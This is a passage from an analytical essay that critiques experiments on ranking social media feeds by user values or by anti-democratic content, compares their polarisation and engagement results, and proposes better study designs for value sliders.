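The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. It averaged 0.06 over 188 feeds, four for each of the 47 people who had all 19 sliders, which means about 53% of pairs were in the same order and 47% in the opposite order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say on their project page that this indicates current ranking algorithms "fundamentally do not reflect users' desired values".

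The figure can't support that conclusion on its own, because a random shuffle would also average zero. It shows that the value-ranked feed differs from X's feed, but not that X's feed fails the user. X's order depends on many things besides values, such as which friends a user replies to and which team she supports, while a post's value scores are the same for every reader, so the two orders could be almost unrelated even if both served her well.

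The correlation also covers only posts that X had already selected. If X had filled the batch with posts that matched her values and then ordered them by how recently friends had written them, the correlation could still be zero. The small positive figure may come from ties, because the system leaves tied posts in X's order. If a quarter of the posts in a list tied with one another, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.06.

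Epstein and colleagues' comparison of X's feed with the posts it drew on is much better evidence of a mismatch, because it measured which values the ranking raised. A simple addition to the slider experiment would be to measure how strongly each person's chosen values appear in X's top twenty posts and in twenty random posts from the same batch. If those values appeared no more strongly in the top twenty than in the random posts, that would directly support the claim that X's order ignores them.

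### Experiments in which researchers chose the values

Other experiments measured whether re-ranking a feed affects its readers. They usually measured all or part of affective polarisation, meaning how much more people dislike the other political party's supporters than their own party's. In each case, researchers decided which posts to promote or demote.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) provided the model for much of this work in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They took eight anti-democratic attitudes from political science, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and scored political posts for how far they promoted each one. They scored the posts first by hand and then with GPT-4, whose scores correlated well with the human ones (0.75). Participants read a prepared feed instead of their own.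 Some saw the feed ranked by engagement, while others saw it with the high-scoring posts moved down, removed, or marked with warnings.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) then ran a field experiment on X itself, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They used a browser extension to re-rank people's own feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

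The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by Stray, Baker and colleagues, randomly assigned people to one of its five rankings or to the platforms' own rankings for six months. The fourth experiment, published in *Nature*, used Bluesky. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady's team compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a "diversified extremity" feed. The last showed fewer toxic posts, fewer posts from extremely active accounts and more constructive posts.

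| Experiment | Setting and duration | People | Main effect | Engagement and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Prepared feed, online | 1,380, then 558 | Dislike of the other party fell by 0.25 standard deviations with demotion | No loss found |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 3 days of baseline and 7 of re-ranking | 1,256 | Feelings about the other party 2.11 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.48 colder with more | No significant change in the 2024 version |
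| Stray, Baker and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 6 months | 9,386 | Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations | Time fell on two platforms and rose on X; user experience fell by 0.038 standard deviations |
| Northwestern University | Bluesky, 8 weeks | 2,000 | Less toxic and outraged content than in the engagement feed | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing; more enjoyment after the election |

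The degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Jia and colleagues found an effect about nine times as large as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Their participants saw a prepared feed of political posts and answered questions straight afterwards, which is close to ideal conditions for finding an effect. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran longer, people used the platforms as usual and saw plenty of posts about other things. Its effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny for one person, but a platform could apply the same ranking to all its users at once and keep it in place.

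The evidence for reduced polarisation is also weaker than the number of participants suggests. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and polarisation just passed the usual threshold for significance. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, the chance of at least one passing would still be about 40%. But the estimates for all five rankings showed less polarisation, and the X experiment found a change in the same direction.

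The two figures in degrees are not directly comparable. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings about the other party. Stray, Baker and colleagues report that the gap between feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Someone who hoped for more warmth between parties might not count that cooling as progress.

Even so, two randomised field experiments with different rankings changed how people felt about their opponents. Earlier large experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation when researchers switched people to a chronological feed or showed them fewer like-minded sources. A likely explanation is that those changes altered the mix of posts only indirectly, while the newer rankings targeted hostile or constructive content itself.

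### The price in use and enjoyment

Reports of the *Science* version describe engagement less favourably than the 2024 version, which found "no significant change". According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to what they saw at slightly higher rates. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports the same decreases in time and likes. These decreases seem small, but the earlier finding did not rule them out.

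In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the worse experience came mainly from two rankings. Adding news lowered the experience score by 0.068 standard deviations, and showing posts that challenged political stereotypes lowered it by 0.064. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones caused no significant drop, yet it reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did (0.042 compared with 0.044). A platform choosing between these two would have good reason to prefer promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones.

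The Bluesky results on use need more caution. The study's supplement, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, states that participants had to keep the assigned feed as their default for all eight weeks, log in twice a day, and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Under these rules, a participant who hated the feed would still have looked active. Participants also reported enjoying Bluesky more with the diversified feed, and this finding is more informative because the rules did not dictate their answers.

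None of these experiments tested whether a feed followed its user's priorities. A participant who wanted heated political arguments could be assigned to a feed that showed fewer of them, and the researchers would have counted any fall in her hostility as a success, even though the feed ignored what she wanted.

The X experiment also shows why a test shouldn't rely only on what users notice. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants reported that the extension had no impact on their experience of X. Yet people in the reduced-exposure group had seen about 91% fewer of the flagged posts than their control group, and felt less angry and sad while reading. If most people can miss a change that large, a user could easily go months without noticing that her caring slider had stopped working.

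### Checking what each slider moves

A better test would start without users. The researchers would take a fixed set of posts, move one slider in steps while leaving the others alone, and record how the top twenty posts change. Moving the slider should shift its own value steadily in the right direction and change little else. The next table illustrates possible results for caring with invented numbers. Each value's score is an average of human ratings from 0 to 6.

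| Top twenty posts | Slider at 0 | Slider at 0.5 | Slider at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Dependability | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Achievement | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Words per post | 25 | 40 | 70 |

Caring rises at each step, and achievement hardly moves. Dependability also rises, which is acceptable up to a point because the two values are neighbours on Schwartz's circle and many posts express both. The researchers could compare its rise with the smallest rise that the available posts allow for the same gain in caring. The last row is more worrying because posts almost triple in length, which means the slider may partly be selecting for long posts.

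This kind of failure is realistic, since Stray, Baker and colleagues dropped a nuance classifier from their rankings because it responded mostly to comment length. A test should therefore track length, topic, political leaning and the kind of author as well as the values on the list.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' own system would fail part of this test. With only one slider moved, its last two columns would be identical.

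People who don't know the slider settings should rate the feed. If GPT-4o both ranked the posts and judged the result, it could misclassify warm phrasing as caring in both steps, and the feed would score well despite the error. Some ratings should also come from the person who set the slider, because readers disagree about which values a post expresses.

### Whose settings?

The main comparison should then be between feeds ranked by a person's own settings and feeds ranked by someone else's. One group uses their own slider settings, each person in a second group gets the settings of another participant chosen at random, and a third group keeps the ordinary engagement feed. If the first two groups like their feeds equally, people may just like value-ranked feeds in general, or like having sliders to move. The test would show that the feed serves individual priorities only if the first group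 likes its feeds more than the second does.

The same comparison would improve the recognisability test. A person who has to pick her own feed from two value-ranked feeds, one of them a stranger's, can't succeed by choosing the more earnest one. The test would be hardest when the two people want similar things, so researchers should report how much their settings differed. Researchers should also keep each participant's protective filters in place, so that someone recovering from an eating disorder isn't shown a stranger's food posts. Participants would need to agree in advance that their other settings might not apply for part of the study.

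Four trials are too few to tell whether the system works for one person, because a guesser has a 6% chance of getting all four right. With twenty trials spread over several weeks, a guesser has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

### Weeks of use, with a way back

Long tests are feasible. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people used the platform's own ranking for at least two weeks before any change, which gave the researchers a baseline. Every group's posts went through the same server and returned after the same half-second delay, so nobody could detect the treatment by its speed. Stray, Baker and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a study of value-based feeds should last at least that long after the baseline.

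During those months, a switch at the top of the screen should let people return to the old feed at any time, with no effect on their payment. The researchers can record which feed people use in the final weeks. Half of each group should start with the switch set to the old feed, to separate people's preferences from the effect of the default.

The study would need about 390 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50% of people keeping a feed. The analysis should include people who leave the study, because the most dissatisfied may leave first. Of the 9,386 people in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 5,294 still had the extension in January 2025.

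A live Bluesky feed wouldn't need an extension and would also work on phones. MySky is an obvious candidate, but it would first need scorers for caring and other values.

### Asking again later

People may keep using a feed they don't endorse, so at the end of the study researchers should show each person samples of the posts that the ranking raised and the posts it pushed out, mixed together and unlabeled. For each post they could ask, as Milli and colleagues did, whether the person wants to be shown others like it. If someone wants more like 60% of the raised posts and 40% of the displaced ones, the ranking has improved their feed by their own account. If the percentages are equal, the ranking has changed the feed without improving it.

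The researchers should also ask her to set the sliders again without seeing their old positions. Together with the ratings of what her feed contained, her new settings would help distinguish failures that need different fixes. If she still wants more caring posts but her feed had few, the fault lies in the classifier, the inventory or the ranking. If her feed was full of caring posts and she now turns the slider down, the feed matched her setting, but the setting was wrong from the start or her wishes have changed. In that case, a better classifier would not help her, but a reminder after two weeks to review the sliders might.
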